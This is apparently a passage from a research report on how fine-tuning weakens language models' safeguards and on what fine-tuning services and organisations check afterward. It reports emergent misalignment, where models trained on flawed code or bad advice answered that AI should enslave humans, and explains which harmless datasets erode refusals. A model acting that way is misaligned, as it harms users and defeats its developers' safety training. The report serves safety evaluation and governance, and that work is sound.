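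The mathematics is sound under the conditions it assumes, but they are demanding. In the example, s would never change if the 0.5 were zero, however long training lasted. Springer and colleagues' argument requires a similar coupling between the new task and the safety-related weights in a real model, which they did not measure because it would have taken too much computation. They call the damage "structurally inevitable" under their conditions, but when they trained Llama-3.2-3B with LoRA on dialogue summaries or on maths problems, its harmfulness score was 1.10 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.11 before training.

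They also tested a simpler measure, the overlap between the change in the weights and the safety-related directions. With full fine-tuning it separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones, but with LoRA it showed no clear relationship to harm. Calculating it also requires the change in the weights, so an organisation would have to train the model first.

### Small updates that add up

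Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, measured how a model's weights move over a whole training run. They trained separate copies of a model to behave more safely or less safely, and recorded the direction in which the weights moved in each case. They then fine-tuned the original model on harmless data and tracked how far its weights moved in each of those directions.

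The weights of three models, trained on two datasets, moved steadily in the unsafe direction and hardly at all in the safe one. The effect on behaviour was uneven. When Qwen3-8B was trained on 5,000 examples from Dolly, its weights first moved quickly in the unsafe direction while its safety score fell from about 5 to 4. The weights then moved more slowly, but the score dropped to below 1. Llama-2 followed a similar pattern, whereas Llama-3.1's score fell more evenly on Alpaca. Larger datasets moved the weights further and reduced safety more.

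This resembles the slow start and sudden failure in the t⁴ law, but in that theory the weights speed up towards the safety-related directions early in training, whereas Wang and colleagues saw them move fastest at the beginning. Their result may be better described as a model tolerating a certain amount of movement and failing once its weights move further than that. The two studies define their directions differently, so neither refutes the other.

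The damage can also come early. Wang and colleagues used a very low learning rate for these runs to see the path clearly. Cao and colleagues used a higher rate and found that a typical run had done 9 points of its eventual 22 points of damage after 25 of 200 steps. If the clinic's engineer saves a copy of the model after each pass, a good safety score for the first copy is weak evidence that the last one is safe.

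### Can safety be separated from ability?

If a model's safe behaviour depended on a separate part of its weights, engineers could in principle protect that part during training. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models and did not find one.

Researchers identified the directions in which safety training had moved a model's weights most. These directions amplified the effects of both useful and harmful training, whereas directions specific to safety should have mattered more for harmful training. Keeping only the part of an update that lay in these directions preserved more of the gain from maths training than keeping a random selection did, and also more of the harm from training on unsafe answers. In another experiment, the researchers mixed 20 percent harmful data into maths data and removed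 the part of the update that lay in the supposed safety directions. This reduced both harmfulness and maths ability.

Ponkshe and colleagues also report that harmful and helpful requests produce overlapping activations. This is compatible with the nearly perfect probes, because two groups of requests can share most of their main patterns of activation and still differ consistently along one line, which is all a probe needs. The weights that produce this difference may also do other things. There is therefore much better evidence for a refusal direction in the activations than for a separate part of the weights that handles safety. Seth and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of a separate part is contested, though their software includes repair methods that rely on it.

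The dispute matters to an organisation mainly because several defences are meant to stop training from changing safety-related weights. If Ponkshe and colleagues are right, those defences will tend to reduce the ability the organisation wanted from fine-tuning.

### Narrow data that contains mistakes

The training data discussed so far has been both harmless and correct. A different problem, called emergent misalignment, can appear when the data teaches a model to do one narrow task badly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

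In one control, the requests explained that the flawed code was for a computer security class, and training on the same flawed answers did not produce the broad misbehaviour. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause it, and the apparent reason for them also mattered.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) hypothesises that training on insecure code erodes the model's earlier safety training, which would make the problem related to ordinary refusal loss. Other researchers have traced it to shifts in internal "personas", activation patterns that each correspond to a kind of character. On that account, training on bad answers strengthens a badly behaved character, which then appears in the model's answers on other subjects.

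The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice, then sent them 520 harmful requests. A judge model scored how harmful the answers were, from 1 to 5.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
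| 100 random Alpaca examples | 1.31 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 2.92 |
| 100 random maths problems | 1.10 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 3.42 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.46 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 3.86 |
| Risky financial advice | 4.71 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 3.78 |

For Llama, the bad advice weakened safeguards far more than the harmless data did. For Qwen, the gap was much smaller, and correct maths problems weakened safeguards almost as much as bad medical advice did. These scores measure compliance with harmful requests, a narrower behaviour than the one Betley and colleagues tested.

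Company data usually contains mistakes, but these experiments don't show that a few of them will corrupt a model. The datasets were bad by design, whereas the clinic's 15,000 messages are probably mostly sound, with scattered errors. A systematic error would be more worrying, such as a standard reply with the wrong dose that staff had pasted into thousands of messages. Repeated mistakes therefore deserve more attention than isolated ones when a clinician reads a sample of the data. If the data includes deliberate examples of bad practice, such as those in staff training material, the text that explains why they are there should probably be kept.

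### Which datasets do more damage

The kind of task in the training data is the most practical clue to whether safeguards will weaken. Cao and colleagues used LoRA to train each of seven chat models on five datasets, three times per dataset. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten points in all 21 models trained on Alpaca, 18 of the 21 trained on Dolly and 15 of the 21 trained on general coding instructions. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where maths training raised compliance by 23 to 35 points. Repeating a run with a different random seed changed the result by a median of five points and sometimes by as much as 26, so even a correct rule about datasets would leave much uncertainty.

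Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern within Dolly. They scored every example by how far it would push a model in the compliance direction. Brainstorming and open-ended questions were common among the riskiest 1,000 examples, while classification and extracting facts from a supplied text were common among the safest. The riskiest examples also had longer answers. This suggests that a clinic training a model to draft replies to patients takes more risk than one training it to sort messages by urgency. But the researchers did not train models on long and short answers separately, so the riskiest examples may have longer answers only because more of them are open-ended.

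Harmless answers to requests the starting model tends to refuse are another warning sign. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) found that training on such pairs weakened safeguards more when the model had been more strongly inclined to refuse. This could matter for medical data, in which a nurse may properly answer an alarming question about overdoses. Nobody has shown how many such messages a real dataset would need to contain to have this effect.

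Harmless examples also vary in how closely their effect on the weights resembles that of harmful data. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes work by He and colleagues in which 100 harmless examples selected for this resemblance raised the rate of harmful answers to over 70 percent, compared with 13 percent for 100 random ones. Avoiding such examples reduces the problem but does not remove it. When Guo and colleagues used the 100 Alpaca examples that this method ranked as least risky, Llama-3.1-8B still gave harmful answers 52.7 percent of the time after full fine-tuning, compared with 76.2 percent for random examples.

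Newer scoring methods do better. Wang and colleagues ranked the examples in a dataset by risk, took five groups of 1,000 from across the ranking and trained a separate model on each. In ten of 12 tests, the share of harmful answers fell steadily from the riskiest group to the safest. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on Dolly, it fell from 79.8 to 4.7 percent. Scores from a Qwen model with eight billion weights also put the groups in the right order for one with 32 billion, so an organisation might be able to score its data with a smaller model than the one it plans to adapt.

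Ordinary content filters are much less useful for finding these examples, because they detect harmful text and the examples contain hardly any. Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard, a widely used safety filter, to pick the 1,000 Dolly examples least likely to be unsafe. Training on them still raised the share of harmful answers Llama-3-8B gave on one test from 12.75 to 66.75 percent. When they trained it instead on the 1,000 examples their own method rated safest, the share was 2 percent.

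The researchers tested these rankings only on Alpaca and Dolly. A clinic can't use a score that correctly orders examples within Dolly to predict a model's refusal rate after training on the clinic's own messages.

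## What do fine-tuning services check before an adapted model goes live?

A fine-tuning service handles both the training data and the finished model, so it can check either before the customer uses the model. Microsoft and OpenAI check both and block models that fail. Google and Amazon offer customers optional tools, but their tuning instructions describe no compulsory safety test. The compulsory tests screen for broadly harmful content and would miss many of the mistakes that matter to a particular bank or hospital.

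### Microsoft's checks on Azure

Suppose a bank wants to adapt an OpenAI model on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to write its letters. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes one automatic check before training and another after it.

Before training, Azure screens the bank's examples for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds such content above a set severity, the job fails and the bank receives a message naming the categories. The bank pays nothing and can correct the file and try again.

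If the data passes, Azure trains the model and then holds simulated conversations with it to check for the same four kinds of harm. Microsoft uses the same approach to test the starting models. If the adapted model produces harmful content at more than an "acceptable rate", Azure refuses to deploy it, names the categories the model failed and waives the training charge. Microsoft doesn't say what that rate is or how many conversations it runs.

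The conversations in the compulsory test probably work in a similar way to those in a related tool that customers can run themselves, since both rely on Azure's built-in safety metrics. Microsoft says that in this tool, a fine-tuned GPT-4o model sends hostile requests to the customer's application. A second GPT-4o, the judge model, labels the risk in each answer, for example from "very low" to "high", and gives its reasoning.

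The bank can't change the thresholds in either compulsory check. Microsoft lets customers configure the filters that Azure applies to requests and answers while a model is in use, but those settings don't affect the fine-tuning checks. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) reported that Azure rejected their organisation's training data for violence, even though the organisation had approval to modify the filters. The organisation said it needed those examples to train a classifier.

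Azure keeps only the verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable". It runs the tests in a private workspace in the customer's own region and does not store the training data for this purpose. This protects the bank's privacy, but the bank never gets a score. In a hypothetical case with a 5 percent limit, a model whose rate of harmful answers had risen from 0.3 to 4.8 percent would get the same verdict as one whose rate had not changed. The bank therefore can't use the verdict to measure safety drift or to choose the safer of two models that passed.

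Microsoft's detailed description names GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, which are no longer the newest models that customers can adapt. Its current page on data handling describes the same evaluation and two verdicts. In October 2025 Microsoft widened that page to cover "Azure Direct Models", a group that includes the OpenAI models on Azure. Under Microsoft's more recent tuning instructions, which cover GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, a customer can pause training and deploy the partly trained model, but only after it has been through the safety evaluation. It is unclear whether the categories and limits are the same for the newer models.

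The same instructions include an option for automatic deployment, which makes a model available as soon as training succeeds, and they list analysing the model's performance as optional. A bank that chose automatic deployment and skipped the analysis would have a live model that none of its staff had tried, with Microsoft's test as the only safety check.

### OpenAI's data screen and refusal test

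OpenAI also screens the data before training and tests the model afterwards. Its error message for a rejected file cites "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or an attempt to make the model produce such content. A customer posted the message in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* says the company tests the model in 13 categories after training. Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories caused the block. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the company runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models.

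Both Azure and OpenAI check for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, but OpenAI also checks for instructions for illicit acts, propaganda, sensitive data and advice that breaks its policies. The extra categories matter because Qi and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning weakened safeguards most on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Azure's categories include none of these, while OpenAI's "illicit" and "propaganda" categories should cover at least some. As Microsoft describes its checks, a bank's model could become much more willing to help with fraud and still pass.

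OpenAI does not disclose its thresholds either, so outsiders can't tell whether its current test would block the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with weakened safeguards that Qi and colleagues produced through its fine-tuning service in 2023.

Customers' complaints give a rare view of the test in operation. In *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, a customer posted the log of a GPT-4.1 mini job. After 47 minutes of training, OpenAI began evaluating the model against its usage policies. A test called "refusals_v3" hit an internal error and failed again on two retries, which caused the whole job to fail. Other customers reported the same fault with unrelated datasets. Blocking a model when the test breaks is the cautious choice, but it left these customers without a model for reasons that may have been unrelated to safety.

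The result of the safety checks can also change when the customer has changed nothing. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that the same dataset, settings and random seed had once produced a model that passed but now produced one that failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. These threads attract people with problems, so they can't show how often the checks go wrong.

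### Google, Amazon and open-weight models

Google's tuning service, long known as Vertex AI, is now part of its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an optional automatic evaluation that customers can request to run when training ends. This feature is still in preview and available in one region. The service itself remains current, since Google's *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains how to adapt Gemini 3.5 Flash.

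For Gemini models that reason before answering, Google Cloud suggests turning reasoning off or to its lowest setting after tuning, because the training examples don't include it. A customer who tunes a model and follows this advice changes both its weights and how it answers. Safety results for the original model with reasoning on would then be an even poorer guide to the tuned model's safety.

Amazon offers fine-tuning through Bedrock, its service for hosted models. AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* recommends a private network for the training data. AWS also advertises configurable content safeguards and detection of personal information. These measures protect the data and the application but don't test how training has changed the model. AWS's *Submit a model customization job for fine-tuning* explains that Bedrock customers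 can fine-tune a custom model again. Each round could change the model's safety behaviour further.

Google and Amazon may run checks that they don't mention in these instructions, but customers can't sensibly rely on them without knowing whether they exist or what they cover.

Some services also adapt open-weight models. A guide to Microsoft's Foundry platform, reposted as SkillsMP's *azure-ai-fine-tuning*, lists Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-32B, Ministral-3B and gpt-oss-20b among the models customers can tune there. It mentions rejected training data and content-safety blocks at deployment, but does not make clear whether these apply to the open-weight models. Even if they do, a customer could train the same open-weight model on its own computers, where the service cannot block the result.

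| Service | Data screen | Test of the adapted model | Power to block | What the customer sees | What the customer is responsible for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, OpenAI models | Four categories | Simulated conversations, four categories | Yes, before and after training | Verdict and failed categories | Keeping to the product terms and code of conduct |
| OpenAI | Usage policies | 13 categories | Yes, before and after training | Failed categories | Evaluating the model for its own use |
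| Google, Gemini models | None described | Optional evaluation | None described | Results of an evaluation it requests | Following recommended fairness, privacy and security practices |
| Amazon Bedrock | None described | None described | None described | No safety verdict described | Securing data and configuring safeguards |
| Azure, open-weight models | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Not set out separately |

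The last column reflects the services' guidance, which is not a contract. OpenAI is the most explicit and tells customers to run their own evaluations to make sure the model suits their use. Google Cloud "encourages" good practice. Microsoft reserves the right to limit a customer's access for severe or repeated abuse. None of the services promises in this guidance that passing a check makes a model safe for the customer's purpose.

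### What data screens let through and what they reject

Stanford HAI warned in its policy brief that data that looks harmless can pass screening and still weaken a model's safeguards. Screening therefore can't replace testing the adapted model, although it can catch openly harmful examples before anyone spends money on training.

Screens can also reject data that a customer has good reason to use. Ayala's classifier could hardly learn to recognise violent text without examples of it. A clinic whose patients write about self-harm, or a charity that answers messages about domestic abuse, could have the same problem.

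Customers often can't tell what they need to remove. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, tried to clean a dataset with OpenAI's public moderation tool, using a very strict threshold, but Azure still rejected it for violence. The error message had a field for the offending lines, but it was blank. OpenAI customers have had similar trouble with OpenAI's own screen, including the one who checked every example with the public tool, which flagged nothing. The Foundry guide includes a script for finding the rejected rows, which suggests that the problem is familiar to regular users of the service.

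The screen may even make it harder to repair a model. To restore lost refusals with a few extra examples, as Guo and colleagues did, a customer has to include harmful requests, paired with refusals, in the training file. One contributor to the "refusals_v3" thread warned that OpenAI's initial scan can reject a file for containing such requests. This is only one person's account, and the error message refers to "too many" violating examples, so a handful might pass. But when a model fails, OpenAI advises the customer to look for areas that need more training data, and a screen that rejected refusals would make that advice hard to follow.

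### What a passing model can still get wrong

A general test can't check whether a model follows rules that the test doesn't include. The loan model that Seth and colleagues trained still refused most ordinary harmful requests but justified more of its decisions by characteristics such as sex or religion. Azure's "hate and fairness" category might catch openly discriminatory language, but the test could find biased loan decisions only if the simulated conversations included loan applications and the judge model's instructions included the lending rules. Testing a model against a hospital's dosing limits would likewise require conversations about doses and a judge model with those limits in its instructions.

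Both services block models that produce too much harmful content, but neither describes a test for over-refusal, so a model that refused everything would presumably pass. If a customer retrained a failing model on large numbers of refusals, it might pass but no longer answer ordinary questions about overdrafts.

The checks only partly cover privacy. OpenAI has two categories that cover sensitive data, but none of Azure's four does. Neither service describes comparing the model's answers with the names and numbers in the customer's own file, which it would need to do to test for the leaks that Choudhari and Singh found in booking-support models.

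Some adapted models also act through other software. OpenAI lets customers train models to produce function calls, which are instructions for another program to carry out. A bank's model might call the right function with the wrong account number. A test for violent, hateful or sexual content is not designed to catch that error.

The service also tests the model before the customer has finished building the application around it. The bank may later add a system prompt, a search over its documents and its own filters. Microsoft warns that an adapted model might not perform as expected if the system prompt differs from the one used in training. Customers can choose to run Microsoft's attack tool on the finished application, which covers some of what the earlier test misses.

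Microsoft also offers an optional side-by-side comparison of the starting and adapted models, using the customer's own test data and ready-made safety evaluators. This gives the bank the before-and-after measurement that the compulsory verdict leaves out. It also helps with borderline results. Fraser and colleagues found that safety scores can vary even between nearly identical training runs, so a model just under Azure's limit might have failed if the bank had trained it again.

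OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 30 November 2026 as the closing date for Evals, the company's own platform for this work, and directs users to another testing tool, Promptfoo.

### OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages, with these dates for new training jobs:

- From 7 May 2026, it accepted no jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there.
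- From 2 July 2026, it also turned away organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- From 6 January 2027, it will accept no new jobs from the remaining customers.

Customers can keep using an adapted model until OpenAI retires its base model. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano on 23 October 2026. It recommends replacing them with newer base models such as GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5.

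A customer who switches to one of those models and relies on prompting goes back to weights that the developer has tested. The system prompt and the finished application still need checking, but there is no longer a risk that the customer's fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals.

Other customers may move their fine-tuning to another hosted service. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026) said in February that existing Azure customers could continue training those two models, and that "hundreds of customers" had used fine-tuned versions of them. A customer who moved from OpenAI to Azure would still face a compulsory test, but with four published categories instead of 13. If the customer moved to Google, the evaluation would be optional.

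Customers could also download an open-weight model and train it themselves, but then no test would be compulsory unless they required one before release.

No good evidence yet shows which of these routes customers are taking. The survey by Notion and its partners ended in mid-June 2026, too soon to show the effect of the closure, and it didn't follow OpenAI's former customers. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, developers discuss lost investment and guess that OpenAI is short of computing power, but one thread can't show where most customers will go.

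Many customers will probably switch to prompting, because it is already the most common method and newer models follow instructions better. Those with a specific reason to fine-tune, such as needing a small, cheap model for a narrow task, are the most likely to continue, and some of them will probably choose open-weight models. If so, OpenAI's withdrawal could reduce the number of adapted models but increase the share that no outside service tests.

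## What do organisations check when they adapt a model themselves?

An organisation that trains an open-weight model on its own computers decides for itself what to test, because there is no fine-tuning service to block an unsafe result. Most such organisations probably check that the adapted model does its job and that the project follows their privacy rules. A minority attack their AI systems to look for weaknesses. Very few seem to have published a comparison of a model's safety before and after fine-tuning.

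Some of this is guesswork, because surveys cover companies' AI systems in general, not the models they have fine-tuned, and public model cards cover only the models that people chose to upload. If a hospital tested its model thoroughly but didn't share the results, those tests would not appear in either source.

### What companies report in surveys

*AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), a benchmark study by the security advisory firm IANS Research, found that about 71 percent of organisations had not yet done any adversarial testing of their AI systems, in which people or programs act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave. Some 37 percent of organisations said it wasn't currently a priority. Only 16 percent listed red-teaming and adversarial testing among the controls they use, so some of the 29 percent who had tested may have done it once and stopped.

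Optro, a software vendor, reports figures of 17 percent for red-teaming and 21 percent for bias and fairness testing. But half of the organisations had usage policies and data governance, and 48 percent trained their employees. Both firms have something to sell to companies that feel unprepared, but their red-teaming figures are only one percentage point apart.

These figures are hard to apply to adapted models. Organisations that can fine-tune probably have more technical staff than average, which would raise the share that test. But a company that red-teamed a bought-in chatbot counts as having tested its AI, even if it never tested the model it fine-tuned.

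Surveys of confidence are even less useful. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Schellman finds AI governance gap amid regulatory pressure* that 74 percent of enterprises believed they were ready for an AI audit, based on the audit firm Schellman's survey of 525 US professionals. Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* covers a survey of nearly 1,000 US business leaders, 78 percent of whom lacked full confidence that they could pass an independent audit within 90 days. The results may differ mostly because people can feel ready without being fully confident. Neither result shows whether anyone outside the training team had tested a model.

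Interviews could show in more detail what organisations check, but researchers have mostly not interviewed the people who fine-tune models. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) reports interviews with 19 practitioners, including some in healthcare and legal services, about how they evaluate products built on language models. The researchers deliberately chose people who work through prompts and product integration. A similar study of the engineers who fine-tune models at hospitals and banks would be more informative than another survey of executives.

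### What the documentation of adapted models contains

Few adapted models on Hugging Face show any sign of a safety test. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) started with about 2,700 public derivatives of four small open-weight models and used keywords to narrow them to 1,298. They then used a judge model to check each model card for any mention of a safety aim or measure, and found one in only 147 cards (11 percent). The share that report an actual test is probably lower, because stating a safety aim was enough to count. The judge model will also have misclassified some cards.

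Studies of better-known models give much higher figures. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the site and found safety-specific fields for 75.2 percent. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards and found that about 65 percent included safety evaluation, while over 90 percent included evaluation metrics. These samples include many starting models from large developers, and the studies counted brief mentions. Chae and colleagues found that the safety text was often a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content, with no account of how anyone had tested the model or where it failed.

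Among the 500 models, download counts explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how much governance information the model cards contained. The developer mattered more, with Meta and Google writing more about safety than Alibaba's Qwen team did.

Hugging Face doesn't enforce a standard model card. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) notes that the entries for the starting model, the training data and the training method can all be blank. *When Models Meet Users* cites an earlier analysis of 159,000 models, which found disclosed training data for only 14 percent. If the clinic started from someone else's medical fine-tune, it might not be able to find out what data that model was trained on.

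Han and Takahashi also ran 15 public tests on derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B and compared the results with those of Meta's own safety-trained version. Two models fine-tuned for function calling lost 1.1 and 5.7 points on safety, a coding model lost 3.1, and Vikhr-Instruct gained 6.2. These changes are smaller than many of the drops in refusal rate in the SafeTune comparison, though the scales differ. The usual model card leaves out these figures, which a buyer choosing between the models would want.

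The people who trained these models may have run tests without publishing them. A student uploading an experiment has little reason to write up a safety evaluation, and a bank may withhold one because the results could help an attacker or a claimant's lawyer. Still, the cards show that an organisation that downloads an adapted model usually can't rely on someone else's test, because it can't see one.

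### Accounts that companies have published

Most published accounts of a release process come from companies that develop models. In its *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, NVIDIA describes sorting models into risk categories by criteria that include their capabilities and where they will run, then storing the evaluation data in its model cards. A clinic could also test more where the risk is higher, but NVIDIA's process for its own models is little evidence of what clinics do.

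Developers don't always test with later changes in mind either. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They looked for four kinds of evaluation they consider suited to the particular risks of open weights. One family had all four, and most had none.

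Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and testing to AI developers, published a rare before-and-after comparison in 2026. *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* reports further training on two of NVIDIA's open models, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt. For Lightning, the company used 500 dangerous requests and 500 harmless ones that resemble them. For Bolt, it wrote 260 requests to profile people, for example by guessing which job candidates were born abroad, and paired each with a lawful version of the same task that involved no profiling.

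| Model and measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lightning: risk score on dangerous requests, reasoning on (lower is better) | 25.8 | 15.3 |
| Lightning: the same score, reasoning off | 56.4 | 38.1 |
| Lightning: over-refusal, reasoning on | 8.0% | 12.5% |
| Bolt: profiling requests declined | 8% | 59% |
| Bolt: lawful twins completed | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Most adapted models lack a comparison like this. Scale AI reported an unflattering result, the rise in over-refusal, and also checked that the models had kept their general ability. But it trained these models specifically to make them safer, and good results advertise what it sells. A company whose customer-service model had become less safe would have much less reason to publish, so published comparisons are likely to look better than the typical result.

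### How common each check is

The table sorts the usual checks by how common they seem to be. "Common" means that about half or more of organisations appear to run the check, and "occasional" means roughly a tenth to a third.

| Check | How common | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the task | Common | *AI Transparency Atlas*: over 90% of cards include evaluation metrics |
| Privacy review | Common | Optro: 50% have usage policies and data governance |
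| Security review, approval of the vendor | Probably common | No direct count; Optro finds written policies about three times as common as red-teaming |
| General safety benchmarks | Occasional | Han and Takahashi: 11% of cards mention any safety aim or measure |
| Red-teaming | Occasional | IANS Research: 16%; Optro: 17% |
| Safety comparison before and after | Rare | Scale AI is an isolated published example |
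| Safety tests specific to the field | Rare | Scale AI wrote its own profiling test |
| Independent sign-off | Probably rare | No direct count; in the survey that Insurance Business covered, 78% weren't fully confident of passing an independent audit |

The placements at the bottom are the least certain, because they rest mainly on a shortage of published examples. Companies may check their models better in private than those examples suggest, but before-and-after comparison is unlikely to be normal when fewer than a third have ever tested their own AI systems by attacking them.

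Approving the vendor also achieves less with an open-weight model than with ordinary software. The law firm Cooley warns in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) that organisations running such models themselves may have no supplier to compensate them for harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory answers. It advises them to set up their own human review, documentation and technical validation.

### Why the second test gets missed

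There is little direct evidence on why organisations skip a safety test after fine-tuning. The way companies approve software and the way fine-tuning works suggest some plausible reasons.

A company usually approves a model by name. Suppose the clinic's security team approved Llama-3.1-8B in March after reading Meta's test results. In June an engineer fine-tunes it on patient messages, and the clinic's list of approved software still shows Llama-3.1-8B. Nobody has broken a rule, but the team approved the original model and the clinic now runs a different one. Many organisations have no such list. In Optro's survey, only 34 percent kept a model inventory.

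One name can also cover models with quite different origins. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* describes how some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models build on weights from Alibaba's Qwen, while others use Meta's Llama or NVIDIA's own. A company that approved "Nemotron" would have approved all of them, even though the safety results for one might not apply to another.

The people who train the model often test it too. The clinic's engineer chooses the training settings, picks which saved copy to use and decides what counts as good enough. The engineer already has messages held back from training to test accuracy, but somebody has to find or write a safety test. The accuracy score may not reveal safety problems, as Seth and colleagues found with the model they trained on medical consultations.

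Engineers who test their own models aren't necessarily careless or biased. A small firm may have nobody else who could run the test.

Fine-tuning can also look like a minor technical change. With LoRA, an engineer adds a small file of weights and edits a line in the settings to load it. The company may log this as a configuration change, like a longer time limit for answers. Reviewers typically check whether the service still works and whether staff can reverse the change. A LoRA adapter passes both checks, so it goes through without anyone asking whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

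Configuration changes can also affect safety. In Scale AI's results, turning reasoning off more than doubled the original Lightning model's risk score, from 25.8 to 56.4. Even after safety training, the model scored worse with reasoning off than the original did with reasoning on. A company that approved every settings change without testing it could lose more safety than the training had gained.

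### What NIST and ISO recommend

Voluntary guidance already covers most of these gaps. The best-known American guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. NIST recommends that organisations keep an inventory of their AI systems and measure performance in conditions similar to actual use. It also recommends that independent assessors, or internal experts who did not build the system, take part in regular assessments. If the clinic followed that advice, someone other than its engineer would also judge the model.

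NIST's generative AI profile, a 2024 companion to the framework, suggests reassessing a model's risks after fine-tuning it or connecting it to a document search. The same suggestion also applies to models from outside suppliers that an organisation uses for a purpose the original tests did not cover. The clinic meets both conditions. NIST does not prescribe a test or set a passing score, so either a one-page memo or a thousand test requests could count as a reassessment.

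ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets them, which they can't do for the NIST framework. The organisation must repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. If a company logs a LoRA adapter as a configuration change rather than a significant change, it may never trigger the new assessment, and the company's certificate could remain valid. The certificate covers the management system, not any particular model.

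Companies do know about these documents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a survey of what influences companies' responsible-AI practices. ISO/IEC 42001 was named by 36 percent, the NIST framework by 33 percent, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, by 60 percent. The GDPR's lead fits the pattern in which privacy review is common and safety testing is not. But a company that names the NIST framework may never have retested a fine-tuned model.

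Chae and colleagues suggest putting the reminder in the model's documentation. Their "safety card" template would tell anyone who modifies a model that its safety results do not carry over and that the new version needs its own evaluation. Engineers would then see the warning when they download the model, rather than in an audit a year later.

### Microsoft and NVIDIA's guidance on open-weight models

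In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that use open-weight models. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduced the guidance on Microsoft's security blog as a shared set of risk definitions, evaluations and controls. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the guidance lists 30 types of risk in five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias.

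The two companies warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without harming its performance on tasks. They also point out that a company running the model itself may have to supply the controls that a provider would otherwise handle.

One recommendation is to "establish provenance before behavior", which means finding out exactly what a file is before testing how the model behaves. A developer can cryptographically sign its weights so that a customer can confirm that the download matches what the developer published. If a model has no signature, the customer should record its integrity as an open risk. Checking provenance first makes sense because behavioural tests can miss a deliberately hidden fault.

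But a signature can't show whether the clinic's training has weakened the model. If the engineer keeps the LoRA weights in a separate file, the original download still passes the signature check, even though the running model behaves differently. If the engineer merges them into the model, the developer's signature no longer matches and the clinic would have to sign the new version itself. Signing would at least identify each version, so an approval could apply to a specific set of weights and lapse when they changed.

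Both companies profit when businesses adopt open-weight models. NVIDIA sells the chips that run them and publishes models of its own, and Microsoft rents out computing power and hosts models on Azure. Defense One's *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (2026) reports that in July Microsoft co-signed a statement by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praising such models. These interests are a reason to be a little wary of the message that companies can manage the risks with the right controls. The warning about fine-tuning is easier to trust because it makes the product look harder to use safely and independent experiments support it.

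### Model Risk Bench

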